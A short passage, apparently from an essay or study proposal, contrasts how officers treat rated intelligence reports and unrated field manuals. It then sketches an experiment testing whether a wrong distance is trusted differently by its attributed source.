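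Intelligence reports and doctrine seem likely to produce different reading habits. Intelligence training teaches officers to doubt their sources, which is why reports are given ratings such as C3, but field manuals are not rated this way. This is another reason the captain might question report 231 and accept paragraph 4-17.

To test this directly, researchers could give officers the same wrong distance, attributed to a current manual, an older edition with its date showing, or a soldier's forum post, and ask them to draw the holding areas on a map. The researchers would also need to record how many officers looked for a newer edition before drawing.
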